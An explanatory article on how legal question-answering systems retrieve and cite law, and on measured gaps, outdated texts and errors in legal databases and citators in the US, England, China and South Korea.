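# Can legal question-answering systems be trusted when their legal database may be wrong or incomplete?

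## How does a legal assistant answer from a database?

A legal question-answering system, or legal assistant, is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written answer with references to statutes, court decisions or commentary. Lawyers use these programs for research, and some people who cannot afford a lawyer use them for advice. A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a text with likely words, writes the answer. In many legal assistants, the system first searches a collection of legal texts, called its knowledge base, and gives the model the pieces it finds. The model then uses them to write the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, both sell RAG assistants.

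Anyone who relies on a legal assistant's answer also relies on the database behind it. That database can become outdated when legislatures amend statutes or courts overrule earlier decisions. Publishers also make copying errors, and no database holds everything. Users can seldom inspect the database, so they do not know how many of these defects it contains.

### Why the systems search

A model without a database answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it retains from training. In law that knowledge used to be poor. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put more than 800,000 queries to four models of the time, none of which could look anything up. Most of the queries asked for a plain fact about a randomly drawn decision of a US federal court, such as who wrote the opinion or whether the court affirmed the judgment below. Dahl and colleagues counted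 an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the recorded facts. By that measure GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of these direct questions and Llama 2 on 88%. (The range of 58 to 82% that sometimes stands for this study comes from a later summary by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*.)

The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal litigation starts. They were also bad at identifying when a precedent had been overruled. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled one of its own decisions, GPT-4 was wrong about three-quarters of the time. These models are several generations old and the figures are out of date, but they show the weakness that vendors hoped to fix with retrieval.

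Magesh and colleagues compare retrieval to an open-book exam. A model working from memory will probably give the right year for the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, but for an obscure case it may produce a year that only sounds right. With retrieval, the system looks up the case first and gives the model the record, so the model only has to copy the date. Retrieval lowers the error rate, but tests of commercial products still find many wrong answers.

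### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator chooses which documents to collect for the knowledge base. This choice determines the system's coverage, the share of the law relevant to users' questions that the knowledge base contains. Coverage can differ greatly between products. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, has access to the company's full collection of cases, codes, regulations and treatises, while Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, searches only a library of about 90,000 guides and other resources that the company's lawyer-editors maintain.

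Software then cuts each document into passages. A passage may be one article of a statute, one paragraph of a judgment or a few hundred words. The system treats each passage as a unit when it stores text, searches it and gives it to the model. Short passages make searches more precise, but cutting can separate a rule from its exception or from the clause that sets when the rule takes effect.

Next comes the index. The older kind lists which words occur in which passage. The newer kind relies on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

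cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

When a question arrives, a component called the retriever turns it into a vector too, picks out its keywords, or does both, then returns the handful of passages that score highest. Some systems then add a filter or a second ranking. The retriever measures similarity between texts, which is a weak guide to legal authority. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real order from a Virginia federal court, written by another judge. They think this probably happened because the short order contains the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

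Finally, the system builds a prompt from the user's question and the retrieved passages, usually with an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model writes the answer and also writes, or at least places, the citations, so a citation can point to a real document that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

### Grounded and correct

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not those passages are true. It is correct if it states the law that governs the question. The minimum age of marriage for women in China is a simple test case. Article 1047 of the Civil Code, in the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民法典* (2020), sets it at twenty. The passages in the table below are invented, except for two real articles.

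| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The retriever returns Article 1047. The model answers "twenty" and cites it. | The retriever returns a faulty copy of Article 1047 with the figure eighteen. The model answers "eighteen" and cites it. |
| Not grounded | The retriever returns Article 1049, on registering a marriage. The model answers "twenty" from memory. | The retriever returns Article 1049. The model answers "twenty-one" from memory. |

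The "twenty-one" mistake is a real example from *Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023). It came from a general Chinese model that had no legal training and no articles to consult.

A grounded but incorrect answer is the hardest kind to catch, because clicking on the citation will seem to confirm it. In a trial before their main study, Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI present the "undue burden" test from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The citation led to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that described the *Casey* test and had not been overturned. LexisNexis's citator, the service that reports whether later decisions have overruled or limited a case, correctly showed a favourable symbol beside *Reynolds*, but that symbol did not indicate that *Casey* had been overruled.

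The definition of "grounded" above is the common one in computer science. Magesh and colleagues use the word more strictly. They call a correct answer grounded only if it cites law that governs the question, and "misgrounded" if it cites law from the wrong jurisdiction. The computer science definition makes faults easier to trace, because it distinguishes a bad passage from a misreading of a good one.

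### ChatLaw, taken apart

ChatLaw, a Chinese legal assistant from a team at Peking University, is convenient to examine because its makers published their scoring rule. The first version, from June 2023, combined keyword search with vector search because its makers considered vector search alone too inaccurate (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023, *ChatLaw*).

The procedure runs as follows. One model extracts *N* keywords from the user's question. An encoder turns each keyword into a vector *k*ᵢ and the whole question into a vector *q*. The program then adds a weighted copy of the question to every keyword:

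*v*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *α* *q*

Each law in the knowledge base has a vector of its own, *l*ⱼ. The program compares every *v*ᵢ with every *l*ⱼ and adds up the results for each law:

*S*ⱼ = cos(*v*₁, *l*ⱼ) + cos(*v*₂, *l*ⱼ) + … + cos(*v*_N, *l*ⱼ)

The method returns the *K* laws with the highest total scores. Because it adds up the scores across keywords, a law that fits several keywords fairly well can rank above a law that fits one of them perfectly. The weight *α* sets how much the full question counts relative to the keywords. When *α* is zero, only the keywords count. As *α* grows, the direction of every *v*ᵢ gets closer to that of *q*, and the method approaches an ordinary vector search with the full question.

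The formula does not include a law's date, the rank of the body that enacted it, or whether it is still in force. A repealed article can therefore rank above the current one because of an incidental difference in wording. In an invented example, a question yields two keywords, and the current article scores 0.80 and 0.70, for a total of 1.50. Its repealed predecessor scores 0.82 and 0.69, for a total of 1.51, and ranks first.

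So the model that reads the results has to deal with any errors in them. The abstract of the first version of Cui and colleagues' paper announced a "self-attention method" that would help the model overcome errors in the reference data. If it worked, it would make an unreliable database much more tolerable. But the method appears only in the abstract, and the paper does not explain how it works. The name is little help, because self-attention is a standard calculation in practically every modern language model, in which the model weighs each word in its input against the others. That calculation works the same way whether a statute in the input is true or false.

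In the first ChatLaw paper, the team did not test the claim that the model overcomes errors in its references. They evaluated it with an Elo ranking, the method chess federations use to rate players, with models in place of players and exam questions in place of games. This ranking shows which model tends to beat which. Testing the claim would require planting known errors among the references and counting how often the model repeats them. Researchers have since run such experiments on other models.

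In a second Peking University project of the same year, Huang and colleagues trained a retriever on consultation questions for which legal professionals had marked up to three necessary articles. On unseen questions, it ranked 54% of the necessary articles first and 81% in the top three. The first figure could not have reached 100%, because some questions need more than one article. The team also found that their model tended to quote every article it received, relevant or not. To correct this, they mixed irrelevant articles into the training examples so that the model learned to ignore them, and they stated in the prompt that some references might be irrelevant. The remedy is clear enough for others to copy, but it doesn't address relevant articles that are no longer in force.

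A 2024 version of the ChatLaw paper describes an almost entirely new design, and its abstract no longer includes the claim about self-attention. Four software agents, modelled on a law firm and working in sequence, replace the single assistant. One asks the user for missing facts and arranges them in a knowledge graph, a structured map of people, events and relations. Another, the Legal Researcher, searches the internet and legal databases for the latest statutes and interpretations. A language model rates each document for relevance, and a "critic" model reviews the drafts. The remaining agents advise and write the report. Cui and colleagues now give outdated law as a reason for the research step, which is an improvement. They also tested the system more broadly, on a legal benchmark, the Chinese bar exam and real consultations scored by legal experts. These tests score only finished answers,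 so they do not measure how often the Researcher retrieved a repealed article or how the rest of the system handled it.

### An error enters

A sample search in the first ChatLaw paper happens to illustrate the problem. The question is about a photo that someone has misused online, and the results include provisions of both the Civil Code of 2020 and the Tort Liability Law of 2009.

By June 2023, the older law had been out of force for almost two and a half years. Article 1260 of the Civil Code, in the official text of the National People's Congress, brought the Code into force on 1 January 2021 and repealed nine earlier statutes the same day, including the Tort Liability Law.

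The search returned both rules because their texts are nearly alike, which gives them nearly the same vectors and so nearly the same scores. The law firm CMS notes in its *Overview on Key Issues of the Tort Liability Part* (2020) that the new Code's part on torts mainly follows the old law and adds little, with 95 provisions against the old law's 92. The announcement of the repeal may well be in the same knowledge base, but it is in Article 1260, which mentions neither photos nor websites. If the base stores one article per passage, a search about a misused photo is unlikely to return Article 1260, so the model receives both rules without the sentence that repeals the old one.

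The model may recognise the older title, or infer from the years that the later law should prevail. It may instead write that the Tort Liability Law entitles the user to have the photo taken down, with an accurate quotation and a working link. That answer would be grounded, but for a photo posted in 2023 it would name the wrong source for the right, and it might also get details wrong where the Code has changed them. A user who based a complaint on it would be citing a statute that is no longer in force.

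Deleting the old law from the database may not solve the problem either. If the misuse took place in 2019, the user may need the Tort Liability Law. Whether a passage is outdated depends on the as-of date, the date whose law governs the question, and the sample search has no way to specify one. Dahl and colleagues pointed out that in American case law, when a court has overruled a decision, a retriever needs some way to distinguish the outdated source from the binding one.

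### Four places to fail

In the photo search, the retriever found an outdated text. An answer can also go wrong because the governing law is missing from the knowledge base, the retriever misses it, or the model misreads a good text. An answer from the database normally has to avoid all four faults to be correct. The invented figures below show what happens to 10,000 questions as each fault is considered in turn.

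| What has to go right | Invented rate | Questions lost here | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base covers the governing law | 0.95 | 500 | 9,500 |
| The stored text is accurate and current | 0.97 | 285 | 9,215 |
| The retriever returns it | 0.86 | 1,290 | 7,925 |
| The model reads it correctly | 0.95 | 396 | 7,529 |

The product, 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.86 × 0.95, is about 0.75. Each rate looks respectable by itself, but together the errors spoil about a quarter of the answers. A better model helps little when most of the errors occur earlier in the system. With these numbers, a model that never misread anything would raise the result only to 0.79, while a retriever that never missed would raise it to 0.88.

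Multiplying the four rates gives a rough estimate that rests on several assumptions, including that each rate covers only the questions that passed the previous stage. If an operator instead measures each rate over all questions, multiplying them assumes that the faults occur independently, which they probably do not. An obscure local by-law is more likely than a civil code to be missing, and also more likely to be out of date and hard to find. When faults overlap on the same questions, fewer questions have any fault, so the true share of questions without one is higher than the product.

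The calculation also assumes that one passage is enough. Many legal questions need a rule, an exception and a definition, which may be in three separate passages. If the retriever has an independent 86% chance of finding each passage, it finds all three only 64% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a broken link always makes the answer wrong, but the model can sometimes answer correctly from its training. If it did so in 30% of the broken cases, the share of correct answers would rise from 0.75 to about 0.83, though some of those answers would be ungrounded. The calculation also ignores abstention, where the system declines to answer because its evidence is insufficient. A system that abstained at the right times would turn some of its 2,471 failures into refusals, which take up the user's time but do not mislead.

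The 0.75 is also an average over the mix of questions the operator happened to test. China's marriage age is in every collection, has its own short article and is hard to misread, so the figure for that question might be near 1. A question about last month's amendment to a municipal parking rule could fail at the first link nearly every time.

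## How accurate and complete are legal databases?

The 95% coverage in the last section's table was an invented figure. Researchers who have measured real collections of court decisions usually find lower coverage, and for some courts it is less than half. They measured the share of decisions in a collection, not the share of users' questions it could answer. A missing ruling that applies settled law to one prisoner's appeal may never matter to anyone who consults a legal assistant, while a single missing statute could make thousands of answers wrong. National statutes at least have an official publisher. The worst gaps are in case law and lower-level regulations.

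### Decisions that never arrive

American lawyers long assumed that Lexis and its rival, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, held nearly every ruling of the federal appeals courts. McAlister (2021) tested that assumption in *Missing Decisions*. The twelve regional appeals courts report each year how many appeals they decided on the merits rather than dismissed on procedural grounds. McAlister searched the commercial services by court and date, without keywords, and compared the number of hits with those totals.

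| Year to 30 September | Merits rulings reported | Hits on Westlaw | Hits on Lexis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, all twelve courts | 34,045 | 24,446 | 24,826 |
| 2018, all twelve courts | 31,408 | 24,425 | 33,528 |
| 2018, Ninth Circuit only | 7,386 | 5,867 | 11,546 |
| 2018, First Circuit only | 760 | 388 | 334 |

In 2017, each service was missing at least 27% of the rulings. The true share missing is probably higher, because the search hits include duplicates and procedural orders that the official totals leave out. These extra hits can hide gaps. In the 2018 row, Lexis appears to hold more rulings than the courts issued, but the surplus comes from a few courts such as the Ninth Circuit, and Lexis still had less than half of the First Circuit's output.

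Courts post rulings labelled "opinions" on their websites for free. Other rulings, which the First Circuit labels "judgments", are in PACER, the federal courts' electronic filing system, which charges ten cents a page and has no keyword search. The commercial services do not routinely pay those fees, so they miss some of these rulings. The label does not reliably indicate what a ruling contains. In *Jones v. Gelb* (2017), the First Circuit let a prisoner's suit go forward against an officer who had allegedly pepper-sprayed him while he was shackled on the ground. McAlister thinks the ruling arguably made new law in that circuit, but it was missing from Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law.

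Nearly nine in ten merits rulings are "unpublished", meaning that lawyers may cite them but they do not bind later courts. The missing rulings appear to come from this group, so a system without them can still state most rules correctly. It will do worse on questions about how courts treat particular kinds of people. Rulings involving prisoners, immigrants and litigants without lawyers seem the most likely to be missing. *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that Westlaw held almost none of a group of immigration rulings decided on substantive grounds, and that Lexis lacked many of them. In a follow-up, McAlister (2023) found that thousands of rulings a year in appeals by people without lawyers still never reached a usable commercial database.

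England has a similar divide between free and paid collections. For *How Public is Public Law?* (2022), Hoadley, Tomlinson and colleagues took 5,408 judgments from the commercial publisher vLex Justis. The judgments dated from 2015 to 2020 and came from the Administrative Court, which reviews the legality of government decisions. A program looked up each one on BAILII, the largest free collection of British and Irish case law at the time, and found 3,001 (55%). The share ranged from 45% for 2018 to more than 80% for 2020.

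Hoadley and colleagues suspect that most of the missing judgments were spoken in court straight after the argument. A private agency transcribes these, and commercial publishers buy the transcripts in bulk under annual contracts that BAILII could not afford. Judgments handed down in writing reach BAILII by email at no cost. Some of the spoken judgments were important, including one in a case that the environmental group ClientEarth brought against the government. The 55% figure covers the period before the National Archives opened Find Case Law, a free official service, in April 2022.

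### Decisions that disappear

A legal database can also shrink. Since 2014, China's Supreme People's Court has required courts to post most of their judgments on one public website, China Judgments Online. The site held more than 166 million judgments in July 2026, according to Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*.

*Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern et al., 2023) counted the judgments from 2013 to 2018 in China's public database of court judgments, first in August 2020 and again in July 2021. Courts often upload judgments late, so the count for past years should hold steady or grow. Instead, the number of criminal judgments fell by 9%, from 6,862,926 to 6,229,773. The number of judgments in administrative cases, in which citizens challenge the state, fell by 5%, while the number in civil cases rose slightly.

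Liebman and colleagues compared the site with their own copy of 42 million cases, downloaded by 2018, to find out which criminal judgments had been removed. For some crimes, officials seemed to have removed every case because a few were sensitive, although most were routine. When the researchers counted again in July 2022, the total number of criminal decisions on the site had risen by 2.6%. The increase came from appeals and sentence reductions, while the number of trial judgments was still falling slowly.

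New uploads also fell to 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million in most of 2023, according to The East is Read's *China's law experts' online judgement publication discussion*. Wu and Yang report a partial recovery since 2024 but do not yet know whether it extends to all regions and case types.

These removals also affect commercial products. The court capped downloads, blocked automated copying and restricted companies that republished its judgments. Many of these companies' sites went offline in 2021, and some of those that stayed online removed case numbers and the names of courts and judges. An assistant built on a 2019 copy may therefore cite judgments that users can no longer check on the official site, while one built today would not have those judgments.

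### What a new product can search

A company that starts a legal assistant must license a collection or assemble one from free sources, which can leave gaps. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, needed the full text of 329 American rulings, all of which commercial services had already analysed. They searched CourtListener, a free collection run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and in August 2025 could retrieve 239, or 73%. CourtListener lacked some of the others. For the rest, Demir and Canbaz had only LexisNexis's own reference numbers, which outsiders cannot easily match to a document.

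Buying the missing texts one by one is possible but slow. McAlister spent about $80 on PACER fees to examine a year of rulings from one of the smaller appeals courts. PACER also covers only the federal courts. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most American cases start in state courts, and nobody gathers state filings in one place. CourtListener has state court opinions and, in November 2026, was preparing to add dockets and filings from five states.

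Coverage of law below the level of statutes depends on who publishes that law. US federal regulations are easy to collect and keep current because the government updates its online edition within days and lets anyone download it in bulk. Agency guidance is harder to collect because it comes as letters, manuals and web pages that agencies can revise without a formal amendment. A town's by-laws may be on its own website or with a private publisher, and individual judges post standing orders on their own pages. An operator has to find all these sources, get permission to copy where necessary, and keep checking for changes. Questions from tenants and builders often depend on this sort of law.

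Legal databases sometimes lack even binding precedents. In February 2019, Westlaw was missing three precedential decisions of the Michigan Court of Appeals, including the state's two leading cases on free speech and restraining orders. Lexis was missing two of the three. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Dark Law* (2019) traced the omission to a federal statute. The problem was corrected within a week of that post, but one of the cases dated from 2017, so lawyers had been searching without it for more than a year.

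### Errors in the stored text

Even when a database holds the right document, the text may contain errors. Older laws and decisions were often added as scans, and the software that converts scans into text confuses similar shapes, so it may read a section sign as an 8. It may also miss a faint decimal point. Readers can correct most of these errors without noticing. Wrong numbers are more dangerous because "within 10 days" and "within 16 days" both make sense, and a reader has to check the original to know which is right.

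Extracting text can also introduce errors into documents that were digital from the start. One program that extracted the text of McAlister's *Missing Decisions* from its PDF turned "first" into "$rst" and "officer" into "o+cer", because the typeface prints certain groups of letters as a single symbol. People can guess the words, but a keyword search for "officer" will miss "o+cer".

Tables cause more trouble, since a fee schedule or a sentencing grid may contain the rule itself. If the publisher stored the table as a picture, a text extractor skips it, and the stored passage refers to "the fees below" without including them. If the extractor reads the table but loses its columns, the numbers may end up beside the wrong entries. In either case, the retriever can find the right passage and the model can still receive useless text.

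Statutes in a database may also contain errors made when they were updated. Legislatures usually amend statutes by instruction, for example by ordering that "sixty" replace "thirty" in a certain subsection. An editor then applies these instructions to produce a readable current text, called a consolidation. Consolidations are often unofficial. The European Union's carry a notice that they have no legal effect. Large parts of the United States Code are only presumptive evidence of the law, so if the Code differs from the act that Congress passed, the act prevails. Databases store consolidations anyway, since hardly anyone could use the instructions alone.

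Codes also keep printing expired provisions. In March 2020 Congress barred many landlords, for 120 days, from filing for eviction over unpaid rent. The ban ended that July, but its text stayed in section 9058 of Title 15 of the United States Code. A database with this section has an accurate copy of the Code, but the reader has to notice the start date and count the days to see that the ban has ended.

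### Citators and their mistakes

The text of a court decision doesn't change when a later court overrules it, so a database needs a citator to show which decisions are still valid precedent. The main American citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, published a comparison of them. He started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*. He collected 357 later citations to those decisions that at least one citator had marked as negative, meaning that the later court had criticised, limited or overruled the earlier decision. He read the later rulings himself to check which citators had labelled the citations correctly.

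Three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, agreed that there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 cases (15%), according to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019). They disagreed partly because some citators reported negative treatment where there was none. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the treatments that Hellyer judged negative, and BCite more than two-thirds.

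The outright misses involved unpublished rulings, which may matter less in practice. The wrong labels are more worrying. The Supreme Court later overruled four of the decisions in the sample. Each citator mislabeled at least one of these, and one citator mislabeled three. Hellyer's method could not catch a negative treatment that all three citators had overlooked, so the real error rates may be higher. But the sample comes from one court and one month in 1984, and editors may handle recent decisions better.

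More recent evidence is limited. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* (2024) lists 114 cases that KeyCite allegedly got wrong. However, LexisNexis sells Shepard's, KeyCite's competitor, and a count of errors alone doesn't show how often KeyCite is wrong.

Demir and Canbaz reused Hellyer's material to test whether a language model could do the citator's work. For each of the 239 rulings they had obtained, they gave several models the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case and asked how the court had treated it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with about sixteen finer labels, at 67.7%.

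The 79.1% is only modestly above the 65% that a program would have scored by always answering "limited or distinguished", a label that was acceptable for 156 of the 239 rulings. A legal assistant's most important task here is to recognise when a decision has been invalidated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine of the 30 invalidations even though the researchers had already picked out the relevant paragraphs. Much stronger models have appeared since, so automated citators can now do at least this well. The Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to prepare.

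### The same search on different services

Two services may hold the same case, but only one may show it among its top results. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) compared the first ten cases that Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext returned for the same searches. On average, 40% of those cases appeared on only one service. About 7% appeared on all six, according to the study's abstract, or on "five or six", according to the ABA Journal. The two oldest services, Westlaw and Lexis Advance, shared only 28% of their top results.

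Mart's study mostly measured ranking, because a case in eleventh place counted as absent. A retriever that passes only a handful of passages to the model applies an equally severe cut-off, and the user may never see the eleventh result. Some of the variation between databases was harmless, since several cases may support the same point. But the share of relevant results also differed, at 67% on Westlaw and 57% on Lexis Advance. These figures are nearly a decade old and come from keyword searches, so they don't show how closely today's vector-based systems agree.

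### Invented cases in real rulings

The defects described so far came from publishers and software, but since 2025 some have come from judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce. The order relied on two decisions that do not exist. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, and the appeals court thought the husband's lawyer had prepared this one, probably with generative AI.

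In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion refusing to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of real cases and attributed invented quotations to them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the suit and misquoted a state law. That October, both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI tools for drafting.

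Real court rulings have therefore included invented law. It is less clear whether that law also ends up in legal databases. Research services seldom carry trial orders like the one in Georgia, but they do carry the appeals court's opinion, which exposes the false citations. The risk is greater for a federal ruling. Westlaw and Lexis told McAlister that they collect from court websites and PACER, so either could have copied a ruling before the judge withdrew it. Withdrawing the ruling on the court's docket does not erase that copy, so the service has to delete the text or attach a warning, and an assistant has to take the warning into account.

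The worry is that a legal question-answering system could retrieve one of these rulings and repeat an invented rule with a real court's authority behind it. None of the three episodes shows that happening. In each, a party to the case spotted the mistakes, but rulings whose errors nobody noticed would still be in circulation and would not appear in any count.

Rulings that punish lawyers for inventing citations pose a more unusual risk, because they may discuss the invented cases in order to reject them. The best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), examines a fictitious decision named *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* at some length. If a system splits that ruling into passages, one passage might describe *Varghese* without the sentence identifying it as fake. Such an accident is plausible but undocumented, and it is a different problem from the deliberate planting of false documents.

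Gaps in coverage make invented cases harder to detect. Hicks explains that Free Law Project's citation checker compares references with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find. A flag is a good reason to suspect a citation, but the case may still be real. For example, a checker that relied on the three big commercial services could flag *Jones v. Gelb*, a genuine ruling missing from all three.

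### No complete list to count against

A database's coverage is the share of all rulings it contains, and the hard part of measuring it is establishing how many rulings there are. McAlister had official summary tables with totals for each court, but a list of individual rulings only for a sample from the First Circuit. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a response to the study, names two limits of the study, which are that it relies on these tables and that it leaves out the Federal Circuit, the thirteenth federal appeals court.

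Hoadley and colleagues treated vLex's collection as the full list of judgments, although in each year BAILII had between 10 and 19 judgments that vLex lacked. One later judgment, *Judson v Amber Valley*, was on Lexis but on none of the four other services they mention. A list drawn up before publication is a better standard for measuring completeness. *Publication of listed judgments*, by the law reports publisher ICLR, compared the contents of Find Case Law during its first year with the courts' daily lists of judgments due.

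China does not systematically publish totals for individual courts, so Wu and Yang estimate them from case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order through the year. If *k* judgments are online and the highest number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

The added term is roughly the average gap between the visible case numbers, since the last case of the year probably lies about one gap beyond the highest number online. Suppose a court has posted 40 judgments and the highest is number 120. The estimate is 120 + 3 − 1 = 122 cases, so about a third are online. The Allies used the same method to estimate German tank production from captured serial numbers.

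Wu and Yang estimate that about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases were published online for 2013 to 2018. They checked their method against 110 totals from court reports and internal statistics, and the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for the others. The formula assumes that every case is equally likely to be online. If a court holds back its December cases, the highest case number online will be too low, and the formula will overestimate the share the court published. The portal also counts a judgment as available when only part of its record is online.

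An assistant's coverage depends on what its users ask, so even a perfect count of judgments would not measure it. To estimate coverage, an operator would need a sample of real questions and a lawyer to find the governing law for each one. The lawyer would have to look outside the database, because a search inside it would not find any law that is missing.

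## What does the assistant do when the governing text is missing or not found?

If the retriever does not return the governing article, the language model cannot determine whether the operator never collected it or the retriever ranked it too low. The operator needs to know which happened to decide whether to add documents or improve the search. The model can answer from what it learned in training, misapply a related passage, or abstain.

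An ordinary vector search returns its top few passages even when none of them has the answer, so it gives no warning that something is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. If a town's parking by-law is not in the database, a question about it will probably bring back parking by-laws from other towns.

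### Why legal searches miss texts

People who ask legal questions seldom use the words of the statute. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with a test called SearchFireSafety. The test covers 131 South Korean statutes and regulations on fire safety as they stood on 30 April 2025, divided into 4,467 provisions. It includes 876 real questions that people sent to the National Fire Agency through a government petition site. The agency's replies cite the provisions they rely on, so the researchers could check whether a retriever found them.

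BM25, a standard keyword method, returned only 23% of the needed provisions in its first ten results. BGE-M3, an embedding model that compares meanings instead of words, returned 54%. Even the first fifty results, far more than an assistant usually passes to its model, lacked over a quarter of the needed provisions.

Another reason, besides different wording, is that legislatures delegate details to other instruments. In Korean fire law, an act states the principle, and an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and a technical standard fill in the specifics. A question often resembles the higher-level text while its answer is in a lower-level one or in a different branch of the law.

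One petitioner asked whether an open-air corridor along one side of a 1,015-square-metre second floor counts as floor area when deciding if the floor is "windowless". Windowless floors can require extensive equipment such as sprinklers. Article 2 of the decree on fire-fighting systems defines a floor as windowless if its qualifying openings add up to no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area. It refers to Article 119 of a decree under the Building Act for the meaning of floor area, which is the area enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions.

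The definition in Article 119 can decide whether the floor is windowless. Suppose the 1,015 square metres include a 55-square-metre corridor, and the openings total 33 square metres. If the corridor counts, the limit is 1,015 / 30, or 33.8 square metres, and the floor is windowless. If it does not count, the limit is 960 / 30, or 32 square metres, and the floor is not windowless. A search for the question easily finds Article 2, which contains the word "windowless". The definition in Article 119 mentions neither windows nor fire, so its vector may be far from the question's.

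### Following the citations

Article 2 does cite Article 119, and a retriever can use that link. Chae and colleagues built a citation graph, a map of which provisions refer to which, from the hyperlinks on the government's legal website. They added references without links, such as "the preceding Article", by searching for typical phrases. Their method starts with the 15 provisions that an ordinary vector search ranks highest. Each of these passes part of its similarity score *S* to the provisions it cites. A provision *n* receives the bonus

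*B*(*n*) = (1 / *L*(*n*)) × Σ *S*(*s*) / *L*(*s*)

where the sum runs over the retrieved provisions *s* that cite *n*. The new score is

*S*′(*n*) = *S*(*n*) + *β* × *B*(*n*) × (1 − *S*(*n*))

The function *L* is the logarithm of one plus a number of links. For *s*, it counts the provisions that *s* cites, so a provision that cites many others passes on little to each. For *n*, it counts the provisions that cite *n*, which keeps a widely cited general article from ranking at the top of every search. The factor 1 − *S*(*n*) makes the bonus larger for provisions less similar to the question. Chae and colleagues set *β*, the weight of the bonus, at 0.3.

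In an invented example, a decree with a score of 0.80 cites a definition with a score of 0.40. If the decree cites three provisions and seven provisions cite the definition, the bonus is 0.80 / (ln 4 × ln 8), about 0.28, and the definition's score rises to 0.45. If the decree cites nothing else and nothing else cites the definition, the score rises to 0.70.

The gains on the real questions were modest. With a small embedding model from the Qwen3 family, the share of needed provisions that appeared in the first ten results rose from 49% to 53%. With BGE-M3, it rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%. Training BGE-M3 on generated questions about the same provisions helped more, raising its share to 57.3%, and the citation method then added another percentage point. Citation links led directly from a retrieved provision to a needed one almost four times as often as links between similar texts, but still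 only about 16% of the time. Many of the missing provisions were probably more than one link away, or the search had started from the wrong place.

Missed provisions also made the final answers worse. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the petition questions and used a second copy of the model to judge its answers against the agency's replies. The judge accepted 59% of the answers when GPT-4o received the correct provisions, 44% when it received the top five results from BGE-M3, and 25% when it received no text. The judge was somewhat strict. When the researchers checked it, it rejected about 15% of the answers that people had accepted as correct. The 15-point drop from the correct provisions to the BGE-M3 results is still a fair indication of how much imperfect retrieval hurts the answers.

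### The right clause from the wrong contract

When documents are nearly identical, the retriever can also find a suitable clause in the wrong document. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) call this document-level retrieval mismatch and measure it as the share of retrieved passages that come from a document other than the one containing the answer. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, the mismatch was over 95% with a standard retriever.

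The questions in this test named the agreement they were about. One asked whether Evelozcity's agreement let the receiving party independently develop information similar to the confidential information. The retriever returned the heading of an agreement from a different company, ROI Corporation. This is probably because a 500-character passage from the middle of a contract seldom repeats the parties' names, so the name in the question has nothing to match.

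Reuter and colleagues tested a remedy called summary-augmented chunking. A language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and software adds it to the start of every passage from that document before the embedding model processes the passage, so each passage includes some information about its source. This roughly halved the mismatch across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, and the system now retrieved the right clause for the Evelozcity question.

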